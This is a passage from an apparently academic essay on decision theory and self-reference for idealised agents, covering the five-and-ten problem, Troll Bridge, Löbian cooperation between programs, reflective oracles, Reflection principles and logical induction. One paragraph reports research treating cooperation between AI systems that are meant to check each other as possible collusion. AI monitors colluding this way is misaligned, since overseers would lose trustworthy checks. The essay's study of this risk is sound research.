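PA has proved nothing false here. The agent doesn't take the ten, so anything follows from the assumption that it does. The agent's mistake is to treat P as information about what taking the ten would bring. More thinking won't correct this mistake, because the agent never takes the ten and so never sees that taking it is worthwhile.

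*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) describes a similar failure in agents that treat their options more evenly than the agent above, which takes the ten by default. (UDT is updateless decision theory, on which an agent chooses a policy by asking what follows if its program adopts that policy.) The paper's agent looks for a provable payoff for each act, then takes the act with the higher one. Suppose it knows that, for the ten, it checks for a proof of payoff 0 before it checks for a proof of payoff 10. If PA proved that the agent takes the five, PA would also prove that it doesn't take the ten, and hence that taking the ten yields 0. The agent would find this proof first and take the five. By Löb's theorem, then, knowing the order of its own search leads the agent to take the five instead of the ten.

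Someone else can exploit the same weakness. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, which credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing the problem, describes an agent that receives a proof from outside and acts on it if it is valid. A malicious proof searcher can give the agent a valid proof that leads it to a bad choice, much as a predictor can control an agent that does whatever it is shown.

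Switching to probabilities doesn't automatically help. The probability of an outcome given an act is normally the probability of both divided by the probability of the act, so if the agent is certain it won't take the ten, the calculation is 0/0. A small chance of a hardware fault makes the calculation possible, but the answer may be bad. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that always turns left because it believes it would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, in which case it would do badly in other ways.

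An agent could instead try each act at random now and then and learn from the results. But an act done rarely and at random may have different effects from the same act done as a policy. In another of their examples, a candidate for a job as a security guard faces an interviewer who can read the candidate's program. A single random theft might go unpunished, but the interviewer would reject a candidate with a policy of stealing.

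A much simpler repair for the two bills is for the agent to ask what the universe would pay if a program that always takes the ten replaced it. Benson-Tilsen acknowledges that this works when payoffs depend only on what the agent does. He doesn't adopt it, because he is interested in agents that can recognise copies of themselves by reasoning, and such an agent may not know which parts of the world to replace along with itself. Soares and Fallenstein argue in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* that agents that are part of the world they act on need a theory of *counterpossibles*, or hypotheticals whose assumption is logically impossible. If a program in fact takes the five, "suppose it takes the ten" is a counterpossible.

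### Taking any act one proves one won't take

The best-known repair is due to Vladimir Nesov, and Vladimir Slepnev published a version of it in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011). The oracle is an imaginary device that correctly tells the agent whether PA proves any given sentence. The agent follows these steps:

1. If PA proves that I won't do some act, do that act immediately.
2. Otherwise, for each act, find a payoff that PA proves will follow if I do it.
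3. Do the act with the highest payoff.

Slepnev calls the first step "playing chicken with the universe". Suppose PA proved that taking the ten pays 0. From the text of the universe, PA also proves that taking the ten pays 10. The agent can't get both, so PA would prove that the agent doesn't take the ten. By the first step, the agent would then take one of the bills PA had proved it wouldn't take, and PA would have proved something false. So if PA is sound, the agent finds only the true payoffs and takes the ten.

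Benson-Tilsen proves that something like this rule is unavoidable in his model. To guarantee the best act in every case, the agent's search must begin, for each act, with a payoff at least as high as any possible outcome. If PA proved that the agent wouldn't do an act, it would also prove that doing the act would yield that payoff, which would lead the agent to choose an act PA had ruled out.

He still finds the rule unsatisfying, because the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge. It is also unclear whether an agent that could edit its program would keep the rule. No real program has the oracle. The rule is also hard to extend to credences, because an agent that immediately takes any act to which it assigns probability 0 may give its other acts infinitesimal probabilities, which aren't a sound basis for estimating their consequences.

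The agent can't prove unconditionally that it will take the ten, just as it can't prove unconditionally that it will never prove its Gödel sentence. But PA does prove "if PA doesn't rule out either act, the agent takes the ten". This follows from the agent's program, because in that case the first step does nothing, leaving only the genuine payoffs to compare. So an agent that is almost certain PA is sound can still be almost certain of its choice.

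### Troll Bridge

Demski presents a more serious objection in *Troll Bridge* and credits the results to Sam Eisenstat. An agent wants to cross a river. It can wade across or use a bridge, but a troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses it for a bad reason. In the first version, the troll does this exactly when PA is inconsistent.

| What happens | Payoff |
|---|---|
| The agent crosses and PA is consistent | +10 |
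| The agent doesn't use the bridge | 0 |
| The agent crosses and PA is inconsistent | −10 |

The agent takes the act with the highest payoff it can prove, and wades if there is a tie. It can prove that wading pays 0, so it crosses only if it proves that crossing pays 10. Let X be "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". The following argument can be carried out in PA:

1. Suppose PA proves X.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses.
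3. Then it has found a proof that crossing pays 10. Together with X, this means PA proves that the agent doesn't cross.
4. But the agent does cross, and PA can prove this by checking the search that led it to do so. So PA is inconsistent.
5. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
6. So if PA proves X, then X.
7. By Löb's theorem, PA proves X.

The agent wades because it is certain that the bridge would explode if it crossed. Demski objects to this reason because it treats crossing as if it could make arithmetic inconsistent. He doesn't object to the choice to wade, since an agent that requires proof can't prove that the bridge is safe.

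In a second version, the agent's choice itself looks wrong. This agent has credences and takes the act with the higher expected utility, but it crosses if it assigns probability 0 to crossing, in line with Nesov's rule. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses under that rule. Suppose the agent can prove that crossing yields −10. Then expected utility would never lead it to cross, so if it crosses at all, it does so under the rule, and the bridge explodes. By Löb's theorem, the agent can prove that crossing yields −10. It refuses to cross even if the explosion would lose it only a millionth of a point, because it treats the explosion as certain.

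Experience doesn't prevent this either. Demski describes an agent that faces the bridge repeatedly and uses logical inductors, which assign credences to unproved sentences. It may cross safely for a long time, earning 10 points per crossing, until it finds the proof and stops crossing.

One commenter thought the agent's reasoning was sane. The agent reasons that if it crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and so must have proved its own consistency. That would make it inconsistent, so the bridge would explode. Demski replied that an agent considering a chess move shouldn't start by assuming that only a mad player would make it, or it may reject a good move just because it expects to reject it. This seems right. In both this problem and the one with the two bills, the agent treats its own act as evidence about its reasoning when it should ask what the act would cause.

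A troll that punishes an agent for its reasons is very contrived, and for any way of choosing, one could probably invent a world where it turns out badly. But the agent's certainty about the explosion is a mistake whether or not it ever meets a troll. Nesov's rule prevents this mistake with the bills but helps cause it at the bridge, so the rule can't be a complete account of how to reason about actions one won't take.

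### Trust that makes itself true

The same circularity can help agents cooperate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Suppose the players are programs that can read each other's source code. A program called CliqueBot cooperates only with exact copies of itself, so it defects if the other program's code has even one extra space.

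In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barász, Christiano and colleagues (2014) study a more flexible program, FairBot, which cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. To see why, let φ be the statement "both FairBots cooperate". If PA proves φ, each program finds a proof that the other cooperates, and so cooperates itself. PA can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it proves φ, and both cooperate. As long as PA proves only truths about what the programs do, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

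FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, though it could safely defect. PrudentBot improves on this by cooperating only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PA alone can't provide this proof when the opponent is FairBot. FairBot defects against a program that always defects only because it can't prove that one cooperates, and PA can't prove that anything is unprovable. So PrudentBot uses PA plus Con(PA) for this check, and the added consistency axiom lets it cooperate with FairBot.

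Real programs can't search forever, so Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, study a program with a limited search, DUPOC(k) ("defect unless proof of cooperation"). It defects unless it finds a proof, at most k symbols long, that its opponent will cooperate. Two such programs cooperate with each other once k is large enough, even though a proof that they cooperate seems to require a proof that they find a proof, and so on past any limit.

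The bounded version of Löb's theorem explains why. Roughly, suppose a theory proves, for every large k, that if φ(k) has a proof within a certain length limit, then φ(k) is true. If the limit grows fast enough with k, the theory proves φ(k) for every k beyond some point. The argument uses a sentence that amounts to "if the agents verify this sentence, they will cooperate". Applying a general proof about all large k to one particular k adds little length, because writing k takes only about log k digits. So the proof for each k grows much more slowly than the limit, and eventually fits within it.

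Nobody has worked out how large k must be for a specific proof system. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, lists this as an open problem. Part of the problem is checking that the system meets a condition the bounded theorem needs. Until someone solves it, we know from the theorem that cooperation is possible, but not whether a program could complete the search in practice.

Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, checked much of this theory in Lean, a programming language for verifying proofs. Where an outcome depends on an unresolved question about proof length, their theorem states that dependence. They also settled what happens when DUPOC(k) meets CUPOD(k), which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. Their argument uses the fact that swapping "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program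 into the other. Suppose DUPOC found a proof that CUPOD cooperates. Swapping the words would give an equally long proof that DUPOC defects, so CUPOD would find it and defect, and the first proof's conclusion would be false. If the proof system is sound, neither program finds a proof, so DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates.

Duclaux and colleagues also consider programs with only partial information about each other. In their experiments, more information led to more cooperation. They treat this as a possible danger, because cooperation between AI systems that are supposed to check each other would be collusion.

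Two FairBots can prove that they will cooperate before they do so. Their rule makes them act on that proof, which benefits both. They avoid the five-and-ten problem because they don't compare the payoffs of their options. Löb's theorem applies equally to a rule under which proving a bad outcome brings it about, so the designer has to choose the rule carefully.

### Reflective oracles

An agent that does the opposite of every prediction can still receive a correct probability. In 2015 Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano described *reflective oracles*, imaginary devices that answer questions about programs that can consult the same oracle. One gives the oracle a program M, which may toss coins, and a number p, and asks whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than p. For programs that always halt, the oracle follows these rules:

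- If the probability is greater than p, it answers yes.
- If the probability is less than p, it answers no.
- If the probability is exactly p, it may answer at random.

Suppose M asks the oracle whether M itself outputs 1 with probability greater than ½, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. The oracle would be wrong if it always answered yes, because M would never output 1, and wrong if it always answered no, because M would always output 1. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, M outputs 1 with probability exactly ½, and the third rule allows the random answer. If M asks about 0.3 instead, the oracle answers yes 70% of the time, so M outputs 1 with probability 0.3.

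One oracle can do this for all programs at once. The proof is a fixed-point argument like the one that shows every finite game has an equilibrium. But no real program can do the oracle's job, because it could then solve problems that Turing's methods show to be unsolvable.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) uses reflective oracles to describe idealised agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. Such an agent can treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do. If it plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy, it expects the copy to choose as it does, so it cooperates. Decision theorists disagree about whether this is rational, since the choice doesn't cause the copy to cooperate.

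M can find out from the oracle that it outputs 1 half the time, but not which output it will produce on a particular run. That output depends on the oracle's random answer, so no further question about M's program would reveal it.

### Whether an agent should want to know its choice in advance

An agent can know what it will choose and still choose it. Someone offered a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill usually knows that they will take the ten. If they try to imagine taking the five, they may think "I'd have to be blind", as Demski and Garrabrant remark, but they can also see that it would leave them with less money. An agent may predict that it won't perform some act, but to choose well it must work out what that act would bring without relying on the prediction.

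An agent also has little reason to want a prediction of the act it is currently considering. If it chooses by comparing payoffs, it will know what it is going to do once it has compared them. A proof of its choice before then would add nothing to the comparison, and in the five-and-ten problem such a proof ruins the comparison. An agent that reacts to every prediction by doing the opposite could rebuild itself to become predictable. If that led it to take the ten every time, the extra money, rather than the prediction, would make it better off.

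Later choices are different, because an agent may have evidence about them that it would be foolish to ignore. When deciding whether to start a long proof, for example, it may have good evidence that it will abandon the work halfway. *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) argues against a blanket ban on using such predictions, but holds that what the agent ideally ought to do still matters to some extent. Other agents may also need to know what the agent will do, just as each FairBot needs to know what the other will do. In these cases, committing early or adopting a program that others can analyse can serve the agent's goals.

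The need to choose therefore doesn't create a residual drive. The equation agent can decide whether to spend another hour on E without first predicting its decision.

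## Trusting one's own beliefs by degrees instead of by proof

A consistent agent cannot prove in its own theory that the theory is sound, but it can be 97% confident that it is. It can also be fairly confident in the beliefs it will hold tomorrow, after another day's work. This kind of trust doesn't require proof, and Löb's theorem doesn't directly rule it out. Self-referential sentences still cause problems if the agent assumes that it knows its own credences exactly.

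### Van Fraassen's Reflection

In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a rule for what an agent should think about its own later credences. Let Cr₀ be the agent's credences today and Cr₁ its credences at some later time. For any proposition A and number r, the rule is:

Cr₀(A | Cr₁(A) = r) = r

The left side is today's credence in A, given that the later credence in A will be r. Van Fraassen called the rule *Reflection*. It differs from soundness reflection (□φ → φ), but it similarly lets an agent rely on a conclusion it hasn't reached yet.

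Under this rule, the agent's credence today must equal the average of the credences it might have later, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is. Suppose the equation agent is about to run a long test. It thinks there is a 30% chance that the test will leave it 90% confident that a particular equation has no solution, and a 70% chance that the test will leave it 20% confident. Its credence today should then be 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41.

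Van Fraassen supported the rule with a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that an agent considers fair but that together lose it money whatever happens. Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, sets out the general form. For example, suppose an agent thinks there is a 50% chance that its credence in A tomorrow will be 0.8. On that supposition, however, its credence in A today is only 0.6. A bookmaker can offer it three bets, with these results in dollars:

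| The agent's bet | Credence becomes 0.8, A true | Credence becomes 0.8, A false | Credence doesn't become 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today it sells, for $60, a ticket that pays $100 if A is true (void unless its credence becomes 0.8) | −40 | +60 | 0 |
| Today it bets $10, at even odds, that its credence will become 0.8 | +10 | +10 | −10 |
| Tomorrow, if its credence is 0.8, it buys for $80 a ticket that pays $100 if A is true | +20 | −80 | 0 |
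| Total | −10 | −10 | −10 |

The agent considers each bet fair when it accepts it, yet it is certain to lose $10.

### Foreseen mistakes

Despite this argument, the rule sometimes gives terrible advice. Briggs collects examples from several philosophers:

- William Talbott imagines that you are eating spaghetti. You expect to forget this meal eventually, and to remember only that you have spaghetti for dinner 10% of the time. Reflection implies that you should be only 10% confident now that you are eating spaghetti.
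- David Christensen imagines a drug, LSQ, that makes people 99% confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. If you are certain that you will take it, Reflection implies that you should already be 99% confident that you can fly.
- Frank Arntzenius imagines that monks toss a coin to decide whether you travel to Shangri-la by the mountains or by the sea. If you go by sea, they will replace your memories with memories of the mountains. You are now in the mountains and can see them. But you know that on arrival you will be only 50% confident that you came this way, because you would have the same memories in either case.

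Another of Arntzenius's cases involves no tampering with memory. A prisoner without a watch knows that a fair coin toss has determined whether he will die in the morning. If he is to die, the guard will turn off his light at midnight. At 11:30 the light will still be on either way, but the prisoner won't know whether midnight has passed, so he will take the light as a sign that he will live. He can foresee this at six o'clock, but it gives him no reason to be more hopeful yet.

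Briggs argues that Reflection holds when an agent is certain that it will *conditionalise* and that whatever it takes itself to have learned will be true. An agent conditionalises if, on learning E, it changes its credence in A to its earlier credence in A given E. Any later credence r in A is then one the agent already has in A given some possible evidence. Averaging these conditional credences over all the evidence that would lead to r gives r, so Reflection follows from the ordinary laws of probability.

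An agent that is less sure of itself can correct for the mistakes it expects to make. Briggs's more general rule is:

Cr₀(A | Cr₁(A) = r) = r − D

D is the average amount by which the agent expects r to exceed what its evidence will support. In an example Briggs takes from Patrick Maher, you are 90% certain that your friend Persi, a magician, knows how a fair coin landed. If he doesn't know, he will guess. He is so persuasive that if he reports heads, you will become certain of it. His report will be correct 95% of the time, since he either knows or has an even chance of guessing right. So D is 0.05, and your credence in heads now, supposing that you will later be certain of it, should be 0.95. D can also be zero because the agent expects to overrate its evidence as much as it underrates it.

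The same idea explains the loss in the table. The agent today values the third ticket at $60 on the supposition that its credence will become 0.8, and it sees a 50% chance that it will pay $80 for the ticket. The expected cost of overpaying by $20 is therefore $10, which is exactly what it loses. Briggs calls the agent's condition *self-doubt* and distinguishes it from incoherence. An agent that expects to take LSQ should doubt its later self, even though a bookmaker could profit from this.

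Critics disagree about what else is wrong with the betting argument. Christensen holds that beliefs at different times needn't agree any more than two people's beliefs do. Briggs replies that an agent can't plan unless its earlier and later beliefs fit together to some extent, which seems right. Michael Rescorla argues in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016) that an agent that violates Reflection doesn't face a sure loss if we define sure loss properly. In *Reflection and conditionalization* (2023), van Fraassen describes Rescorla's definition as a weakened concept of sure loss. Van Fraassen (1995) had already replied to critics without relying on Dutch books, noting that most of their examples resemble the story of Ulysses, who foresaw that the sirens' song would disturb his judgement.

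Briggs does accept one consequence that many people find odd. A scientist at a small university has what looks like strong evidence for a discovery, but she knows that most scientists in her position find good reason to doubt their discoveries within three months. Briggs thinks the scientist should lower her confidence now if she expects to respond correctly to true evidence. The poor record of such discoveries is evidence she already has, which makes this seem less odd.

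### Letting a later self decide

An agent might defer to an expert, either another agent or its own later self, that isn't certain what its own credences are. Philosophers call such an expert *modest*. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) point out in *Deference Done Better* that principles like Reflection become inconsistent when the expert is modest. Suppose the expert's credences might be given by the function P, and that P assigns only 0.9 to the proposition "the expert's credences are P". If you then suppose that this proposition is true, deferring completely would mean giving it a credence of 0.9, but your supposition requires a credence of 1.

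A common repair is to adopt the credences the expert would have after learning its own credences. Dorst and colleagues object that this would let you defer to someone you regard as an anti-expert, whose opinions tend to lead away from the truth. They propose in *Deference done better* that deferring to someone means preferring to base any decision on their opinions instead of your own.

Dorst and colleagues show that this preference is equivalent to a condition on estimates. For any quantity X and number t, if you suppose that the expert's estimate of X is at least t, your own estimate must also be at least t. They also prove that the preference is equivalent to always expecting the expert's estimates to be more accurate than yours.

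You can defer in this sense without adopting the expert's exact credences. The LessWrong post *local trust* gives the example of Alice, who is overconfident when she is 75% confident. Suppose she is equally likely to end up 25%, 75% or 90% confident that it will rain, and you think the chance of rain in those cases is 20%, 70% and 95% respectively. Someone offers you a $72 ticket that pays $100 if it rains. You think the overall chance of rain is about 62%, so on your own you would refuse.

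If you let Alice choose, she will buy the ticket when she is 75% or 90% confident. You expect to lose $2 in the first case and gain $23 in the second, so you gain $7 on average. You should let her choose, even though you would refuse the ticket if you knew she was 75% confident. With these numbers, letting her choose is at least as good for every possible bet on the rain.

This is close to what an agent needs when it hands decisions to a successor. An agent that relies only on proof faces the Löbian obstacle because it has to prove that whatever its successor does will work. An agent that uses credences needs only to expect the successor to decide better than it would itself. That expectation can be wrong, and the equivalence doesn't establish when the agent should hold it.

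### A sentence about its own probability

If the agent's credences are the output of a program, the diagonal lemma gives a sentence C equivalent to "my credence in C at noon is below ½". In the morning, the agent should have credence 1 in C on the supposition that its noon credence will be below ½, since C would then be true, and credence 0 on the supposition that it will be ½ or more, since C would then be false. Reflection instead requires the agent's morning credence in C to be r on the supposition that its noon credence in C will be r, and this fails for every value of r.

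The problem gets worse if the agent knows its exact credences at noon. If its credence in C is below ½, it knows that C is true and should have credence 1. If its credence is ½ or more, it knows that C is false and should have credence 0. So its credence in C can't be coherent if it knows exactly what that credence is.

Michael Caie argued in 2013 that sentences like this can make it rational to be incoherent. Suppose we measure inaccuracy by squaring the gap between each credence and the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0, and adding up the results. The agent needs a credence in C and a credence in its negation, and the laws of probability require them to add up to 1. These are some of its options:

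| Credence in C | Credence in not-C | Is C true? | Inaccuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ¼ | ¾ | Yes | 9/16 + 9/16 = 1⅛ |
| ½ | ½ | No | ¼ + ¼ = ½ |
| ½ | 1 | No | ¼ + 0 = ¼ |

The most accurate coherent pair of credences is ½ in C and ½ in not-C. But an agent with credence ½ in C makes C false, so it can become more accurate by raising its credence in not-C to 1. Its credences then add up to 1½, and no other pair is more accurate.

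Jason Konek and Benjamin Levinstein defend the usual laws by arguing that beliefs should fit the facts, so we should hold the facts fixed when we compare beliefs. If we hold C true, credences of ¼ and ¾ have an inaccuracy of 1⅛, while Caie's pair has 1¼. If we hold C false, they have ⅛ and his pair has ¼. So ¼ and ¾ are more accurate than his pair either way. But an agent that adopted them would make C true and end up much less accurate than one that took Caie's advice.

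The reply is convincing as an account of what it means for a belief to fit the evidence. We don't usually think a belief is better because holding it changed the facts to match. But the reply doesn't help the agent at noon, because any coherent credence in C will still look wrong to an agent that knows exactly what that credence is. It seems better to give up the assumption of exact self-knowledge than to give up coherence.

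### Probability in place of truth

Tarski showed that no consistent theory of this kind can define truth for its own language. In 2013 Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Barász proposed a substitute in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*. They add a symbol ℙ to the language, intended to stand for the probabilities that a function P assigns to all its sentences, including sentences that contain ℙ. For every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b, P has to satisfy this condition:

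If a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < ℙ(φ) < b) = 1.

In other words, whenever one of P's probabilities lies strictly between two numbers, P assigns probability 1 to the statement that it does. The two numbers can be as close together as one likes, but P needn't assign probability 1 to the correct exact value. A fixed-point argument, like the one that proves games have equilibria, shows that a coherent P satisfying this condition exists.

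Now let C be equivalent to "ℙ(C) < ½".

1. If P(C) were below ½, P would be certain that ℙ(C) < ½. That is C itself, so P(C) would be 1.
2. If P(C) were above ½, P would be certain that ℙ(C) > ½. That implies that C is false, so P(C) would be 0.
3. So P(C) is exactly ½.

This isn't a contradiction, because the condition then doesn't determine whether P places ℙ(C) above or below ½. P assigns probability 1 to ℙ(C) lying between 0.49 and 0.51, and also between 0.4999 and 0.5001, but only probability ½ to ℙ(C) being below ½.

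P can still assign probability 1 to a false sentence. Let G be equivalent to "ℙ(G) < 1". If P(G) were below 1, P would assign probability 1 to "ℙ(G) < 1", and therefore to G, which contradicts the assumption. So P(G) is 1, and P assigns probability 1 to the false sentence "ℙ(G) < 1". The error about P(G) is smaller than any positive fraction and never leads to a contradiction within P, much as the agents in the procrastination paradox never reach one.

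A more practical drawback is that no program can compute P. P assigns 1 to every theorem and 0 to every sentence the theory refutes. Suppose a program could approximate P well enough to sort sentences into "at least ½" and "below ½", with arbitrary choices for values near ½. Let D be a sentence equivalent to "the program puts D in the lower group". If the program puts D in the lower group, the theory proves D, so D has probability 1 and belongs in the upper group. If the program puts D in the upper group, the theory refutes D, so D has probability 0 and belongs in the lower group. The 2013 result shows that a coherent set of beliefs about one's own beliefs exists, but an agent still needs some way to approach such beliefs by calculation.

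### A market in unproved sentences

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, describe a program that does this. They begin with a problem for ordinary probability theory. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, this follows logically from 1 + 1 = 2, as every mathematical truth does. Under the laws of probability, a statement is at least as probable as any statement that implies it, so an agent that obeyed them would have to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. Real agents haven't calculated the digit and need some credence in the meantime.

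Dutch book arguments are too strict in the same way, because a bookmaker who has calculated the digit can take money from anyone who hasn't. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore protect the agent only against bookmakers with limited time to calculate, and they allow it to lose some money while it learns.

The agent runs a market in sentences. A share in φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. Each day the agent sets a price for every sentence. Its price for φ on day n, written Pₙ(φ), is its credence in φ that day. Meanwhile, a program slowly lists the theorems of T.

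A *trader* is a strategy for choosing what to buy and sell each day based on that day's prices. It is *efficient* if the time it needs on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Its orders must also vary continuously with the prices, so it can't buy a thousand shares at every price below 50 cents and none at 50 cents or more. We value the trader's holdings under every assignment of truth values that the theorems listed so far don't rule out by simple logic. The trader *exploits* the market if the highest of these values grows without limit over time while its possible losses stay within a fixed bound.

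The agent is a *logical inductor* if no efficient trader exploits its market. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can satisfy this criterion for any T whose theorems a program can list. Their algorithm gives each of a growing number of traders a limited budget and combines them into one large trader. Each day it looks for prices at which the combined trader can gain at most a tiny amount, whatever turns out to be true. Such prices exist because the traders' orders vary continuously with prices.

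### What a logical inductor comes to believe

The price of every sentence converges to a limit. If the price of φ kept rising above 60 cents and falling below 40, a trader could keep buying low and selling high, and its profits would grow without bound. The limiting prices also obey the laws of probability.

The agent can learn patterns much faster than it can find proofs. Suppose a program can quickly list theorems, one for each day, whose proofs are extremely long. If the agent kept underpricing them, a trader could profit by buying a share each day and waiting for the proofs to appear. So the agent's credence in each day's theorem approaches 1 as the days pass, even though its own search may not reach the proof for centuries. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning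 to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's conjectures after verifying enough of the earlier ones.

The agent never becomes certain about an undecidable sentence. Its credence in a sentence φ converges to a limit below 1 if T doesn't prove φ, and above 0 if T doesn't refute φ. So an agent that reasons from Peano arithmetic will always keep some credence that equation E has a solution, although E has none. But it does stop expecting to find one. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the agent's credence on day n that a search for a solution will succeed within f(n) steps approaches 0.

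The agent's beliefs about its own consistency follow the same pattern. If T is consistent, the agent's credence that T has no contradiction within the first f(n) steps of a search approaches 1. Its credence in Con(T) stays below 1, because T doesn't prove Con(T). Most mathematicians probably believe something similar about set theory. They don't expect anyone to find a contradiction in their lifetimes, but few would claim to be absolutely certain that there isn't one.

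A logical inductor also learns to know its own current credences. If its credence in the day's sentence lies between two numbers by a small margin, it becomes almost certain of this, and the margin can shrink over time. It needs the margin because some sentences are about the agent's own credence in them. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a friend with a precise brain scanner who asks how confident you are that at 10 a.m. tomorrow you will give this very claim a probability below 80%. If you become confident that the claim is true, your confidence should fall, and if you become confident that it is false, your confidence should rise. They prove that a logical inductor's credence in such sentences approaches 80% and ends up so close that the agent can't tell which side of 80% it is on.

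### Trusting later credences

A logical inductor satisfies an approximate version of the averaging rule that follows from van Fraassen's Reflection. Its credence on day n is close to the credence it expects to have on a later day f(n), and the difference approaches zero as n grows. Satisfying this rule isn't enough for trust, because an agent could be 50% confident of φ today while believing that it will later work out the answer and then believe the opposite of what it found. Its expected later credence would still be 50%, as the rule requires.

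Trust would roughly require the agent to have a credence of at least p in φ, on the supposition that its later credence in φ will be above p. This fails as an exact rule for the same reason as before. Let φ be equivalent to "my later credence in φ is below p". If the agent supposes that its later credence in φ will be above p, it should conclude that φ is false.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove a version that replaces the sharp threshold with a gradual one (Theorem 4.12.4 in the 2016 paper). They count a later credence with a weight of 0 if it is p or less and a weight of 1 if it is at least p + δ, with the weight rising steadily in between. If p is 0.8 and δ is 0.02, a later credence of 0.79 has weight 0, 0.81 has weight ½ and 0.83 has weight 1. Let W be this weight and let 1(φ) be 1 if φ is true and 0 otherwise. The theorem concerns the agent's expectations on day n, written Eₙ:

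Eₙ(1(φ) × W) ≳ p × Eₙ(W)

The sign ≳ means that any shortfall approaches zero as n grows. Roughly speaking, the agent expects φ to be true at least 80% of the time when its later credence in φ is clearly above 80%. The self-referential sentence no longer causes a problem, because the later credence in it comes so close to p that its weight is almost zero, and so are both sides of the inequality.

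The theorem establishes a kind of self-trust for credences that Löb's theorem rules out for proofs. A consistent agent can't prove "if I prove φ, then φ" for every φ, but a logical inductor expects its later high credences to be mostly correct for every sequence of sentences that a program can generate efficiently.

### What the guarantees leave out

All these results concern what happens eventually. Before that, a logical inductor can hold absurd beliefs for a very long time, and the bounds on how quickly it improves are poor. It also uses its resources inefficiently, since it has to compete with every efficient trader. Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

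The agent also has no general way to tell when a credence has settled. Suppose it could calculate, for every sentence, a day after which its credence stays within ¼ of the limit. After that day, its credence in any theorem would be at least ¾, and in any sentence T refutes at most ¼. A program could then separate the theorems from the refutable sentences, which the argument about D rules out. So the agent's credence in E may have settled without the agent being able to find out.

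For an undecidable sentence, the limit needn't be close to the truth. Two logical inductors that reason from ZFC could settle on 0.3 and 0.7 for the continuum hypothesis without either violating the criterion. An agent could even keep its probability that E has a solution above one half, as long as it keeps moving the date by which it expects to find one further into the future.

The algorithm also doesn't make choices, including about what to think about next. Garrabrant and colleagues say it is unclear whether the algorithm has good beliefs about counterpossibilities, and Demski's bridge problem suggests that it sometimes doesn't.

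### Whether the agent has accepted its limits

An agent with beliefs like these can assign a probability to an undecidable equation E having a solution, much as it would to rain tomorrow, and bet or plan accordingly. It can act without a proof that its theory is consistent because it is confident that no contradiction will turn up in any period that matters to it. It seems to have accepted its limits, at least in how it acts.

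A sceptic could reply that the agent has only changed the question. It wanted to know whether E has a solution and whether its own reasoning was sound, but it now has only a price for bets on E and an expectation that its later prices will be better than its current ones. An agent whose theory is false can have the same kind of self-trust. Suppose a logical inductor reasons from Peano arithmetic plus the false axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. It becomes almost certain both that a contradiction exists and that no search of any length it can calculate will find one. It trusts its later beliefs just as much as an agent with a sound theory does. The guarantees also assume that T is consistent, which the agent can't prove in T.

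The sceptic is right that credences don't remove any of the limits. T still leaves E open, and putting a number on one's confidence in T doesn't justify certainty about it. But an agent that has to act usually needs an answer to choose well, and a reasonable credence can serve that purpose when no answer is available. Asking how confident to be, instead of what can be proved, is then a sensible response to the limit.

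Degrees of belief help the equation agent less, because its rule forbids entries without a proof. Even if the agent is 99.9% confident that E has no solution, it must leave the line blank. It can still use its credences to judge which searches are likely to succeed, but whether a search is worth making also depends on how much the agent values a proof and what resources the search would use.

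## When it is rational to stop looking for a proof

An agent that has worked on equation E for a long time without an answer can keep searching or do something else. According to decision theory, it should choose the option with the higher expected utility, as with any other choice. If searching takes time or other resources, an answer has limited value, and there may be no answer to find, a rational agent gives up after finitely many steps. It can stop without proving that E is undecidable, and while still thinking that an answer may exist.

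### Free information

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that an agent never lowers its expected utility by accepting free information before it makes a decision. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) points out that Hosiasson had already published a version of the argument in 1931. The philosopher Frank Ramsey, who died in 1930, had also proved the result, in a note later published as *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990).

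Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, imagines someone deciding whether to go outside. Staying in is worth 8 in any weather. Going out is worth 14 if it is sunny, 6 if it is windy and 1 if it is rainy, and the person thinks these are equally likely. Going out is worth 7 on average, so they should stay in. Now suppose they can find out for free whether it is rainy. If it is, they will stay in and get 8. If it isn't, they will go out and get 10 on average. Finding out first is therefore worth ⅓ × 8 + ⅔ × 10 = 9⅓, which is more than the 8 they would get by staying in without checking.

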